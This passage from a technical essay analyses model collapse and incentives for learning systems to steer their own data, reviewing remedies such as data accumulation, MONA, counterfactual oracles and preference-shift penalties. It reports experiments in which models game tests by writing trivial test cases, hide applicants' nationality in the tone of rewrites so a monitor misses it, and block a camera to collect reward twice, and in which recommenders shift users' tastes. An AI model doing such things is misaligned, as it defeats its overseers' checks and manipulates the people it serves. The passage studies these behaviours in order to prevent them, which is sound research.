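Accumulating data still worked at a temperature of 0.3, where biased sampling severely degraded the models trained on replaced data. But the accumulating models also saw more data each round, which could explain their advantage. As a control, Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the data but generated a larger synthetic set each round, to match the size of the accumulated pool. The small GPT-2 then reached a loss of 2.18 in round 4. The extra data prevented a bit more than a third of the damage, and keeping the old data prevented the rest.

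They explain the difference with a linear model, which predicts a number from $d$ inputs using $T$ examples per round, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$. After $n$ rounds its expected error is:

$$\text{replace: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot n \qquad\qquad \text{accumulate: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}$$

Under replacement, every round adds the same amount of new noise. Under accumulation, the data from round $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the pool when they arrive, so their noise adds $1/i^2$ to the squared error. The sum of these terms never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. Replacing the data with synthetic sets that grow linearly gives $\sum 1/i$, which grows slowly but without limit. After a hundred rounds, the multipliers are 100 for replacement, 5.2 for replacement with growing datasets and 1.63 for accumulation. A developer who has only synthetic data could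 still bound the error by growing the datasets faster than linearly, but Xu and colleagues point out that larger datasets require more computing power and that a biased fitting method needs even faster growth.

A model trained once on the original data has a multiplier of 1 rather than 1.64, so in this setting the later rounds only make it worse. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) finds the same 1.64 when a learner estimates an average from an accumulating pool with no new real data. The learner would be more accurate if it ignored everything after the first round. The TinyStories models did improve under accumulation, probably because each made one pass over a larger pool and so trained for more steps.

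Rare features can disappear even when the loss stays bounded. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on photographs of faces. With accumulated data, the error rose much more slowly than with replaced data, and the generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender. But the models seemed to stop generating glasses and accessories. They could still reproduce glasses in a photograph they were shown, so they had kept the information, but their samples rarely included it. For someone who needs rare cases, this is tail loss, even though accumulating data is supposed to prevent collapse.

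Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, extended the comparison to Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on about 12,500 instruction-and-answer examples. Replacing the data again raised the loss, while accumulating it did not. The two teams share several members, so this is not an independent replication. *Collapse or Thrive?* also solves the one-dimensional Gaussian chain. With 100 samples per round and accumulated data, the average variance settles at 98.4% of the original, and individual runs stay near that average because each new batch moves the pool less than the one before. With replaced data, a typical chain keeps 36% of the original variance after 100 rounds, and the variance continues to shrink.

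Accumulation requires more compute with each generation, since the tenth model trains on ten times as much data as the first. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tried a version in which the pool grows but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. In all five of their settings, the final loss was between those of the other two regimes. It usually levelled off, but at a higher value than with the full pool.

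### Add fresh real data

Accumulation alone keeps a model from getting much worse, but it doesn't repair anything. Hardt makes this precise for an idealised language model with unlimited data and exact fitting. Let $P_t$ be the probabilities that the model in round $t$ assigns to the next word in some context, and let $P^*$ be the probabilities in real text. If each training set contains a synthetic share $\lambda$ from the latest model and a real share $1-\lambda$, then

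$$P_t - P^* = \lambda^t\,(P_0 - P^*)$$

With 90% synthetic data, the gap shrinks to 35% of its original size after ten rounds and to 1% after 44. If the first model gave an idiom half its true probability, the tenth successor would give it a probability about 17% below the true one. The gap still closes if the share of real data shrinks over time, as long as the shares add up to infinity over all rounds.

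If the developer instead keeps every synthetic batch and adds $r$ units of fresh real data and $g$ units of generated data per round, the gap shrinks only in proportion to

$$t^{-r/(r+g)}$$

Halving the gap takes roughly a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed when 10% of each addition is real, and four times as many when half is real. The gap closes slowly because the old pool matches the old model and keeps the new model close to it. With no fresh real data, the gap stays at its original size.

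This result and the linear model's concern different errors, which is why their advice seems opposed. With finite samples, old synthetic batches help to average out each round's noise. Hardt's assumptions remove that noise, which leaves only the first model's mistakes, and old batches preserve those. In practice both errors are present, so a sensible compromise is to keep all the human text and discard synthetic text as it ages, which requires knowing which text is synthetic.

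Amin and colleagues study a learner that can't distinguish synthetic examples from real ones and gives them all equal weight. A share $\alpha$ of every batch is synthetic. When the learner estimates an average, its error after $t$ rounds falls in proportion to $1/t$, the normal rate, if $\alpha$ is at most one half. Above that, the error falls as $t^{-2(1-\alpha)}$. At 90% synthetic data, a hundred rounds remove only about 60% of the error, compared with 99% for clean data.

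Classification can fail more completely, because a learner that picks the rule with the fewest errors can stop improving. This can happen when more than half of the new labels come from the latest model, since wrong labels then outnumber correct ones wherever that model is mistaken. Amin and colleagues construct other algorithms that succeed at any level of contamination. They don't consider how much computation these algorithms require, so the results show that success is possible but don't provide a practical method.

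The amount of real data matters as well as its share. When Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on different mixtures, adding a small number of synthetic examples lowered the loss if there were 1,024 or fewer real examples. With more real examples, adding synthetic data almost always raised the loss. In some comparisons, removing all the synthetic examples improved the model more than doubling the real ones.

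### Why one result blames 1% of the data

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a conclusion that sounds incompatible with all this: as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. They study linear regression on a mixture of real and synthetic examples. When the total number of examples $n$ is much larger than the number of inputs $d$, the error on real data in their simplest case is approximately

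$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2c^2$$

Here $p$ is the synthetic share and $c^2$ is the average squared difference between the true answers and those a model would learn from the synthetic data. More data shrink the first term but not the second, so the error levels off above zero unless $p$ goes to zero. Dohmatob and colleagues call this "strong model collapse".

The theorem covers any constant share, so the 1% is an example and not a threshold. *Context Collapse* (2026) attributes a figure of 0.1% to the same work. Under the theorem, the error at 1% can't fall below one ten-thousandth of $c^2$. If $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ are both 1, this floor matches the ordinary error only once there are 10,000 examples per input. At 10%, the two match at 100 examples per input.

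Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error keeps growing over rounds, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether it keeps falling as the dataset grows. The same system can look reassuring by the first test and worrying by the second if its error stays level from round to round but is higher than it would be with real data alone.

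The rest of the disagreement comes from Dohmatob and colleagues' assumption that $c^2$ stays fixed while $n$ grows. If the synthetic data come from a well-fitted model trained on $n_0$ real examples, their formulas make $c^2$ about $\sigma^2 d/n_0$, which is that model's error. The floor then drops whenever the generator gets more data, as the error does in the linear model of Gerstgrasser and colleagues. Mismatch from finite samples shrinks in this way, but more data doesn't reduce mismatch caused by a low sampling temperature or a fixed house style, so the pessimistic assumption of a fixed $c^2$ is better in those cases.

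Dohmatob and colleagues also trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on simple stories mixed with its own imitations of them. Moderate synthetic shares delayed the improvement from extra data. They expect a plateau to follow, but the experiment showed only the delay. The kind of synthetic data probably matters as much as the share. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that most of the benefits in a single round of training came from text a model had rephrased. Textbook-style text a model had written from scratch often worsened results, even when most of the mixture was natural text.

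The theorem still applies when the data is reweighted. As the dataset grows, the best weight for the synthetic examples approaches zero. Repeatedly mixing new outputs with real data restores the normal rate of improvement, but in an experiment with equal parts real and synthetic data, it did worse than training on the real half alone.

### Verify or filter the synthetic data

Verification checks an output against something outside the model. A developer can run generated code against tests or generated proofs through a proof checker, and discard whatever fails. This keeps many of the model's errors out of the next round of training, so it is well suited to limiting the damage from fitting errors.

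A check can't bring back what the model no longer produces. If there are ten correct ways to write a function and the model has forgotten three, all of its programs can pass without restoring those three. An imperfect check can also narrow the data. Suppose the tests wrongly reject 10% of correct programs in a common style and 20% of those in a rare style. Each round multiplies the ratio of rare to common programs by 8/9, so after ten rounds the ratio is 31% of its original value. A team should therefore measure the pass rate separately for rare kinds of correct output.

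Tests take work to write, and an essay or an email often has nothing to test. Developers then use a quality score or people's preferences instead. Both select among acceptable outputs, and that selection alone can shift the distribution.

### Detect where the text came from

Keeping human text while discarding synthetic text requires a way to tell them apart. The most reliable way is to record the text's origin when it appears. The writing-assistant company can log which suggestions its users accepted, although the log doesn't cover other companies' assistants. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) also lists watermarks, which are detectable patterns that a generator adds to its outputs so that developers can filter out those outputs later. Watermarks help only if the generator's owner uses them and the pattern survives editing.

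*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring a collection of unknown origin as a whole instead of judging each document. The score combines three statistics: the variety of the vocabulary, how sharply the frequencies of rare word sequences drop off, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. It measures how far these are from their values in text that predates widespread AI writing. In small experiments, the score ranked collections by how contaminated they were, even when the synthetic text came from a model family that wasn't used to set up the score.

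Legal documents, clinical notes and source code are repetitive, so they can look synthetic by these measures. Myakala and colleagues had to calibrate the alarm threshold separately for each field. A simpler threshold raised about four times as many false alarms as intended. A filter that misclassifies specialised prose as machine output deletes human writing, and could even cause the tail loss it was meant to prevent.

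It isn't clear that the deletion is worthwhile. In a fine-tuning test, the contaminated data didn't reduce accuracy, so pruning had no lost accuracy to recover. The test was small, and its synthetic text came from a single generation of models or from handwritten templates, so it is weak evidence about text that has been through many rounds of generation.

### Put the fixes through the unit test

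The prediction test with the lever shows what mixing in fixed data does to an incentive. Predicting just over 0.5 for the lever costs 0.25 in squared error and removes the variance $v$ of the other number on the next step. Suppose that only a share $\lambda_s$ of the *scored* data responds to the learner, and that the rest comes from a fixed record in which the other number always has variance $v$. Once steering is under way, the expected losses per step are:

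$$\text{honest:}\quad 1 + v$$

$$\text{steering:}\quad (1 + 0.25) + (1-\lambda_s)\,v$$

Steering is worthwhile when $\lambda_s v > 0.25$. In the original test $v$ is 1, so the incentive disappears when fixed data make up at least three quarters of the score. Steering still does better with half the score fixed, at 1.75 against 2 without it (lower is better), but does worse with 80% fixed, at 2.05 against 2. Over only two steps, $\lambda_s v$ has to exceed 0.5, because the first step brings no benefit.

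Below the threshold, learners have no incentive to steer, but the cull still ranks them on data they have influenced. If the other number became more variable, with $v = 2$, steering would again be advantageous at any share above 12.5%, even if nobody changed the training or the cull.

The threshold also depends on steering making the learner's predictions worse on the fixed data. The learner in the unit test receives no input, so it has to make the same prediction on the fixed data as on the live steps. If it could tell them apart, as a language model often can with an old web page and a current conversation, it would steer only on the live steps. It would gain $v - 0.25$ on each one, and no amount of fixed data would remove the incentive.

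The same is true of the writing assistants, because the two versions do equally well on old text. If the company scored the versions on 90% old text and 10% new text, the stock-phrase version's advantage would shrink from 0.4 bits per word to 0.04 but wouldn't disappear. The cull would need about a hundred times as much scored text to rank the versions as reliably, and a company with many users may have that much. If the stock-phrase version were 0.1 bits per word worse on old text, its advantage would disappear at a threshold of 80% old text.

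All of this concerns the scored data. If the company adds its archive to the training set but keeps ranking versions by last month's text, $\lambda_s$ is still 1, no matter how much the archive reduces collapse.

If the company extends accumulation to the score, it discourages versions from starting to steer late but protects those that started early. Suppose the score covers a pool of everything that a version's users have written, in equal monthly batches. From the fifth month on, the newest batch is less than a quarter of the pool, so in the unit test the gain from a single month of steering could no longer offset the loss. But easy batches never leave the pool, so a version that has steered since the start has made almost all of its pool easier and keeps that lead over an honest rival.

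Fresh text weakens the incentive only if it comes from people the model hasn't influenced. Hardt's convergence result requires the same condition, because it assumes $P^*$ is fixed. If the assistant makes its users' writing blander, the model converges on that writing, and faster if the company collects more of it. In the score, this text belongs in $\lambda_s$ even though people wrote all of it.

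Filtering has this problem even with a perfect detector. Suppose 0.3 of the 0.4 bits come from stock phrases that users accepted and 0.1 from the plainer sentences they now type themselves. The detector removes the accepted phrases and correctly keeps the typed sentences, so the version with the stock phrases still wins the cull by 0.1 bits. Over many culls, this filter would favour versions that influence people in ways it can't detect.

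Verification removes the incentive if the score is the pass rate on a fixed set of problems. If users supply the problems, an assistant could raise its pass rate by encouraging requests that are easy for it, and all its answers would be correct.

### How to read a "no collapse" result

When a team reports that its fix prevented collapse, it has usually shown that the loss on held-out real data stopped rising over the rounds it ran. In the language-model table above, the accumulated runs cover four rounds. The result supports using the same data regime with similar models and similar sampling. Rare cases may still have disappeared, as the missing glasses show, and the model may still be worse than one trained on real data alone.

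The experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues and by Kazdan and colleagues are no evidence about whether accumulating data encourages or discourages steering. Both groups trained single chains of models on finished datasets and never chose between rival models by how well they predicted data they had influenced. No step could have rewarded steering, so the results would have been the same whether or not accumulation discourages it.

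A system that steers can pass the usual test. If the company keeps its archive in every training set and checks each version on old text, both versions can keep scoring 4 bits while one makes its users' writing more predictable every month. Comparing those users with a group that sees no suggestions would reveal the change, and shuffling the scores would show whether the cull caused it.

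## Removing the incentive and checking what that does to collapse

If shuffling the scores shows that a cull rewards steering, the simplest remedy is to drop the cull or run it on text from before the assistant existed. A company that wants its ranking to reflect current writing needs something less drastic. Researchers have proposed rotating the learners, shortening their horizon, scoring them only on cases they couldn't affect, and correcting or penalising their scores for influence on people. These methods change what a learner gets credit for, but they don't make a finite sample more representative, so a developer has to check separately whether they reduce collapse.

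### Rotating learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy for incentives that an outer loop reveals. The method runs $N$ learners in $N$ copies of an environment and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. If $N$ is larger than the number of steps between culls, no learner returns to a copy before the next cull.

The prisoner's dilemma test shows why this works. Let $c$ be 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. The reward table is then equivalent to

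$$\text{reward} = c_{\text{previous}} - \tfrac12\,c_{\text{now}} - \tfrac12$$

A learner that stays in one copy takes both the previous and the current action, so it benefits from cooperating. Under rotation, another learner took the previous action. In a large population where half the learners cooperate, each learner inherits 1/2 point on average from that previous action, so cooperators average −1/2 and defectors average 0. Cooperating still gives the next learner in that copy a full point, but that learner competes with the cooperator to survive the cull.

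In both unit tests, context swapping reduced steering to nearly the level of learners without a cull. It also stopped the Q-learning failures, which occurred without an outer loop, because a learner's current action was no longer paired with a reward from its own previous action. The exception was the population of ten with a cull after every step, where some cooperation remained. The reward formula may explain this. An inherited action is worth twice as much as the learner's own choice, so a cooperator that follows a cooperator outranks a defector that follows a defector. Defectors that follow cooperators rank highest, and a large population usually contains many of them, but a population of ten may have none for the cull to copy.

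Swapping hides only the benefits that arrive after the learner has left. The stock-phrase assistant makes its users' text easier to predict within a month, while it is still serving them. If the company rotated the user groups at the start of each month and scored the versions at the end, that assistant would keep its whole advantage. The company would have to rotate the groups just before scoring, so that each version was scored on users whom another version had influenced.

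The method also needs copies that are interchangeable and don't affect one another. Simulated environments can meet this condition, but groups of people become different over time. The simulated news sites all started with the same readers, whose tastes then diverged, so the best recommendations for one site could be wrong for another. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping is unsuitable there for this reason. In their trials, it mainly slowed learning when there was no cull.

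Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reran the simulation with 100 random seeds and found that swapping reduced the drift in readers' tastes at first but increased it later. They suggest that constant swapping slows learning early on but later makes the recommender more accurate, so it shows people the same topic more often. They also point out that each learner eventually returns to the same readers, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it. With 20 sites and 2,000 steps, a learner visits each site about a hundred times.

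### Shortening the horizon

Setting the discount factor to zero doesn't guarantee a myopic learner, as the Q-learning failures and the effects of the cull showed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* warns that it is often hard to tell whether a system is myopic. It also notes that myopic systems are less capable and that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

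*MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a way to train an agent on one step at a time without giving up long plans. Each step earns its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, and training maximises only the current step's total. The agent can therefore learn a long plan if the overseer can see why each step helps. The overseer must make the estimate without observing what the step led to. The paper proves that the agent then has no incentive to control later states or rewards, although it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

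One of the paper's experiments resembles steering within a single task. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code and earned reward when the code passed those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests that its code could pass easily. The model earned high measured reward, but its code did badly on held-out tests. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

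In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then make a decision from the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always indicated the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrite, and a monitor didn't detect it. MONA-trained models didn't do this, and they scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

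In a simpler grid-world experiment, the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, but if it blocks a camera, it can push in two and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original team's released data, that the agent cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.0% under MONA, which produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. These figures confirm the original results but aren't an independent replication.

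The overseer in those runs had perfect foresight. When Heath replaced it with learned classifiers, the best run showed no cheating but completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that has barely learned the task may not have had time to learn to cheat either, so we can learn little from this result about whether learned approval is safe.

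Approval that depends on outcomes can bring the problem back. In the loan experiment, the researchers tried basing approval on what a frozen copy of the decision-maker did with each summary. The model again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the frozen copy responded to it. The writing-assistant company would make a similar mistake if it approved suggestions based on how predictable the user's text was a month later. It could instead ask editors whether each suggestion improves the draft. Even then, if the company discarded some MONA-trained assistants each month based on their users' later text, it would restore the credit for influencing that text that the training had removed.

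The main drawback of MONA is that an agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. The paper's example is "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. The paper says this drawback is worth accepting only when outcomes are hard to evaluate and mistakes are serious, and it advises against using MONA for the systems of early 2025. Richard Ngo has separately objected that a model trained myopically may learn its own goals and plan for them regardless of the training horizon. The paper accepts this, and claims only that MONA stops reinforcement learning from rewarding such plans.

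### Scoring only the cases a prediction couldn't affect

A learner gains nothing from influencing the world through its predictions if it is scored only on predictions nobody saw. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies this idea to an "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions. Occasionally, at random, the setup hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, people read the answer and the oracle's reward is zero whatever happens. Its best strategy is therefore to predict what will happen if nobody reads the answer.

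The experiment testing this used a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, whose undisturbed profits ranged from 0 to 25. A company with an undisturbed profit of $f$ made $f$ when its prediction was hidden, and $0.7f + 0.6p$ when people could read the prediction $p$. The network learned only from the hidden cases, and its error on those went to zero. Its error on the published cases did not, because publishing a prediction changed the profit. For example, publishing a prediction of 6 for a company with an undisturbed profit of 6 raised its actual profit to 7.8.

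If the network had instead retrained on published cases, each new prediction would have equalled $0.7f + 0.6p$, and the predictions would have settled at $1.75f$. For the same company, that prediction is 10.5, and it comes true because people believe it. The counterfactual oracle avoids this self-fulfilling forecast, but its published answers are less accurate about what actually happens. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that this can be acceptable because someone who asks about future risks wants to prevent them, so a useful warning should turn out false.

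Hiding answers also has a practical drawback, because the oracle learns nothing from the answers people use. A variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* hides answers only in the system's planning model, so no real answers have to be hidden. The oracle's answers then depend on how well that model represents a world without them. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the actual world beside the one without the answers, and no path leads from the actual world to the oracle's reward.

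The company could apply the idea by withholding suggestions from a random control group of users and ranking every version on the text they write. If those users still write as people did before the assistant existed, the two versions tie at 4 bits per word and the advantage of the stock phrases disappears. The control group must see no suggestions from any version. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly point out that if people respond to an oracle's hidden answer by asking a second oracle, the first oracle's score again depends on a world that a prediction has influenced. Even with all suggestions withheld, people in the control group may pick up stock phrases by reading what assisted users publish.

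### Removing credit for one kind of influence

Sometimes a developer wants a learner to influence some things but not others. For example, a news site may want to earn its readers' loyalty without shaping their tastes. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world *delicate* if its ideal state is hard to specify and deliberate action could easily harm it. Their *path-specific objective* gives a learner credit for its effects on reward except those that pass through the delicate part. To calculate the reward, the developer assumes that the delicate part developed as it would have under some default behaviour.

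In their simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, so an ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Under the path-specific objective, the agent is scored as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it still responds to the person's position but has no reason to change it.

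For the simulated news site, the designers treated readers' tastes as delicate and changed only the score used to cull networks. Three versions of the new score estimated how well each network would have done if tastes had stayed at their starting point, had developed under random recommendations, or had followed a simple forecast. All three slowed the drift in tastes without much loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. Readers' loyalty changed as much as before, as the designers intended, so a learner could still gain by driving away readers who are hard to predict, and the audience could still narrow.

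Tastes also kept drifting, as they did even under random recommendations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say their method is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that influence is unlikely to do harm when there is no incentive behind it. They know of no general way to prove stability. Outside a simulation, the method also depends on assumptions about cause and effect that experiments can't fully check when influence takes more than one step.

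The choice of default behaviour raises a further objection. Scoring a system by people's initial preferences can lock those preferences in, according to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. It describes a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging the unhealthy thinking a user approved of at the start, even though the user would later have questioned it. Scoring the system by the preferences people would have developed without it avoids some of this lock-in, but gives the system no credit for helping people develop better ones.

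### Penalising changes in what people want

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, penalise a recommender for changing users' preferences. They train a model of users on records of what a recommender showed and what people chose, then use it to simulate how a new recommender would change their tastes. The penalised recommender maximises the sum of three scores, which value the items people choose by their current tastes, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. A recommender that changes people's tastes a lot does well on the first score and badly on the other two.

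The experiment used only simulated users, and the simulation made some tastes easier to satisfy to create an incentive to manipulate. The table gives each recommender's total value under the three sets of tastes.

| Tastes used to value the items | Myopic, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Myopic, penalty | Long horizon, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
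| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender drove users towards a single taste. The myopic recommender did too, but to a lesser extent. The penalty cut the long-horizon recommender's value under current tastes, the usual measure of engagement, by about 30%. The higher sum is weak evidence of success because training maximised it. The plots of users' tastes are better evidence, since they show tastes staying closer to their initial and random-recommendation paths.

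Those figures come from recommenders trained and evaluated with access to the true simulated users. When Carroll and colleagues trained the recommenders on the learned user model instead, the penalty still raised the true sum, from 3.36 to 15.52. But the learned model estimated the unpenalised sum at 7.17, more than double its true value. A company relying on such a model could rank its recommenders correctly and still underestimate how much the worst one was changing people.

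A penalty also does more than remove an incentive. Krueger and colleagues distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. The penalised recommender has an incentive to preserve them, so it might avoid showing people a good argument that would change their minds. Carroll and colleagues accept that their measure will penalise harmless changes. They propose it as a cautious way to flag recommenders for investigation, and don't think it captures everything that makes a change good or bad.

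### Trying the same remedies on collapse

The Gaussian chain collapses even though it is already fully myopic. Each fit minimises the loss only on a finished sample. Setting a discount factor to zero would change nothing, because the chain has no future reward to discount. The same is true of ordinary retraining as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define it.

Context swapping doesn't slow collapse either. Suppose ten learners rotate among ten chains. In every round, each learner moves to another chain, fits a curve from scratch to the 100 numbers there, and replaces them with 100 draws from that curve. Any other learner would have fitted the same curve, so each chain's log-variance still falls by about 0.01 per round. Swapping changes only which learner fits which curve. A plot of variance by learner would show jagged lines because the learners keep switching chains, but the average would fall at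 the usual rate.

Rotation also fails if the team adds the selection step from the earlier ten-chain example. The curve fitted to the narrowest sample still replaces the other nine, whichever learner fitted it, so the chains narrow as quickly as before. Swapping separates a learner from the data it influenced, but a learner that refits from scratch takes on the previous learner's influence as soon as it moves to a new chain.

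Rotation can slow collapse if learners carry something from one chain to the next, as a language model does when its training continues from old weights. The chains then partly share their samples. At the extreme, if every learner fitted all ten samples together, each fit would use 1,000 numbers and the log-variance would fall by only about 0.001 per round. But the team could get the same benefit by pooling the data without rotating the learners.

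Scoring on uninfluenced cases helps more, but mainly if those cases also enter the training data. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment they do, because the network learns only from the hidden cases. But if the company uses its control group's text only to rank versions, the next training set contains as much assisted text as before.

Suppose the company makes each training set from 5% the group's text and 95% text from the latest model. By Hardt's formula for an idealised model, the gap between the model and real text would shrink to 60% of its original size after ten rounds and to 10% after 45. The company should use different people's text for training and scoring, because otherwise a version could improve its score by memorising the text it is scored on.

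Ranking on the control group passes some information about real text to the next round, even if none of that text enters training. In the ten-chain example, keeping the curve that best fits the original data would largely prevent collapse, because wider curves would fit better whenever the chains had become too narrow. This works because a Gaussian has only two parameters to preserve, its mean and its variance.

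Each cull selects four of the twenty assistants to copy and four to discard. There are about 8.8 million ways to do this, so a cull can convey at most about 23 bits of information, while a language has many thousands of rare phrases. A cull also can't restore an idiom that all twenty assistants have lost.

Path-specific scores and preference penalties could protect variety in training data when it is disappearing because people's tastes are changing. If a news site's readers keep their different tastes, their clicks remain varied training data. Neither method would keep an idiom in the writing assistant's vocabulary if the scrape had missed it.

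### What passing an incentive test allows

If a learning process passes the unit tests, it didn't noticeably reward steering in those environments, with that number of learners and that interval between culls. If the real system's outputs are still narrowing, the next possible causes to check are sample sizes, sampling settings and changes in the outside world. The real system still needs the shuffled-score test, because context swapping did well in the unit tests but failed on the simulated news site. The unit-test result would be out of date if the company later changed how it chooses between versions.

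Passing the prediction test is not evidence against collapse, because the test never trains a learner on model output. A learner that estimates averages from small samples would predict values near zero, stay well below the 0.5 threshold and pass. If the same learner trained on its own output, its variance would shrink, as in any other Gaussian chain.

A system that passes the test can still influence people. The random recommendations changed the simulated readers' tastes even though there was no incentive to change them.

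## Judging loops in which outputs are selected before training

In many systems, people or software select which of a model's outputs become training data, so neither simple story about the writing assistant fits. This selection makes some outputs more common than others, but model collapse can happen without it. The selection may also depend only on how good an output looks now, in which case the output gets no credit for changing later data. To classify such a loop, one has to know what the selection depends on and whether earlier outputs changed the people or software doing it.

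### Imitating what people pick

The image generator Midjourney shows four images for each prompt, and users choose one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged images, so a model that trains on it imitates the users' picks. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse this kind of loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In each round, a model produces $K$ candidates and a person picks one. A candidate's chance of being picked is proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where the reward $r(x)$ measures how much people like output $x$. The next model fits the picks as closely as it can, without access to the rewards or the rejected candidates.

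Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^{r}$ rises in every round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward among the first model's outputs. The average keeps rising for as long as the outputs differ in reward, so the variance of the reward eventually goes to zero.

Suppose the writing assistant shows two suggestions at a time, and users prefer one of two phrasings in 60% of direct comparisons. If the preferred phrasing makes up a share $p$ of the suggestions, its share in the next round is $p + 0.2\,p(1-p)$. Starting from 50%, its share reaches 89% after ten rounds and 99% after twenty. This calculation already assumes unlimited data and exact fitting, so a larger dataset wouldn't slow the narrowing.

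When there are many candidates, $t$ rounds of this process give the same result as a standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which maximises a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the first model. Here the penalty has weight $1/t$. A team that only trains models to imitate selected outputs can therefore be optimising a reward that nobody specified.

Outputs can stay varied after selection if many of them share the top reward, because those outputs keep their original proportions relative to one another. A team should therefore measure variety directly instead of inferring it from the spread of the ratings.

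Including real data in training limits the narrowing but doesn't remove the effect of selection. If half of each training set is original text in which the two phrasings are equally common, the split in the example settles at 55 to 45.

This loop doesn't reward steering, because users compare only the two suggestions in front of them, and the chosen one gets no extra reward for its effect on later text. Replacing the users' picks with random ones would stop the narrowing, except for any caused by sampling error. That test shows whether selection causes the narrowing, but not whether selection rewards influence.

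### When people disagree or models learn from each other

A 60% preference can arise in two ways. Every user might lean slightly towards the popular phrasing, or 60% of users might always choose it while the other 40% always choose its rival. With two suggestions, both cases give the same formula and the popular phrasing takes over. With more suggestions, the second case instead settles at a split of 80 to 20 for three suggestions and 68 to 32 for four, approaching 60 to 40 as the number grows.

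Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, prove a general result for many candidates and two competing preferences. Each pick follows the first preference with probability $q$ and the second otherwise. If the two preferences have separate sets of favourite outputs, the model ends up with a mixture of both sets. The first set's share lies between

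$$\frac{q-\kappa_1}{1-\kappa_1} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{q}{1-\kappa_2}$$

where $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure how strongly each preference also favours the other's set. For example, if $q$ is 0.3 and both leaks are 0.1, the first set keeps between 22% and 33% of the outputs. If $\kappa_1$ exceeds $q$, the lower bound is zero and the first set might disappear.

The theorem shows only that the favourites survive. It assumes that every output outside the two sets becomes less likely in each round, so a phrasing that neither group ranks near the top still disappears.

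The assumption of many candidates also matters for a real product. Suppose a fraction $m$ of users always picks a rare phrasing when it appears among $K$ suggestions, and other users never do. The phrasing's share of outputs is then multiplied by about $mK$ in each round, so it can recover only if $mK$ is greater than 1. With 10% of users and four suggestions, the phrasing loses 60% of its share per round.

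A company can also lose the benefit of disagreement by averaging everyone's ratings into one score before it selects outputs. The averaged score is a single reward, so the result of Ferbach and colleagues applies again, and repeated training concentrates the model on the outputs with the highest average.

When models train on each other's outputs, the effect of curation can weaken or reverse. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies pairs of models, such as an image captioner and an image generator. If both train on enough real data, the pair settles at one stable point. But increasing the share of human-picked data for one model can make that model match its users' preferences less well there. The picks change the first model, its outputs change the second, and the second model's outputs become training data for the first. So if a team adds curation and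 user satisfaction falls, the team can't conclude that users picked badly.

The people selecting outputs sometimes choose badly on purpose. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) consider a company that pays people to choose outputs that a rival's real users would dislike. They find that adding real data isn't always enough to protect the rival's model.

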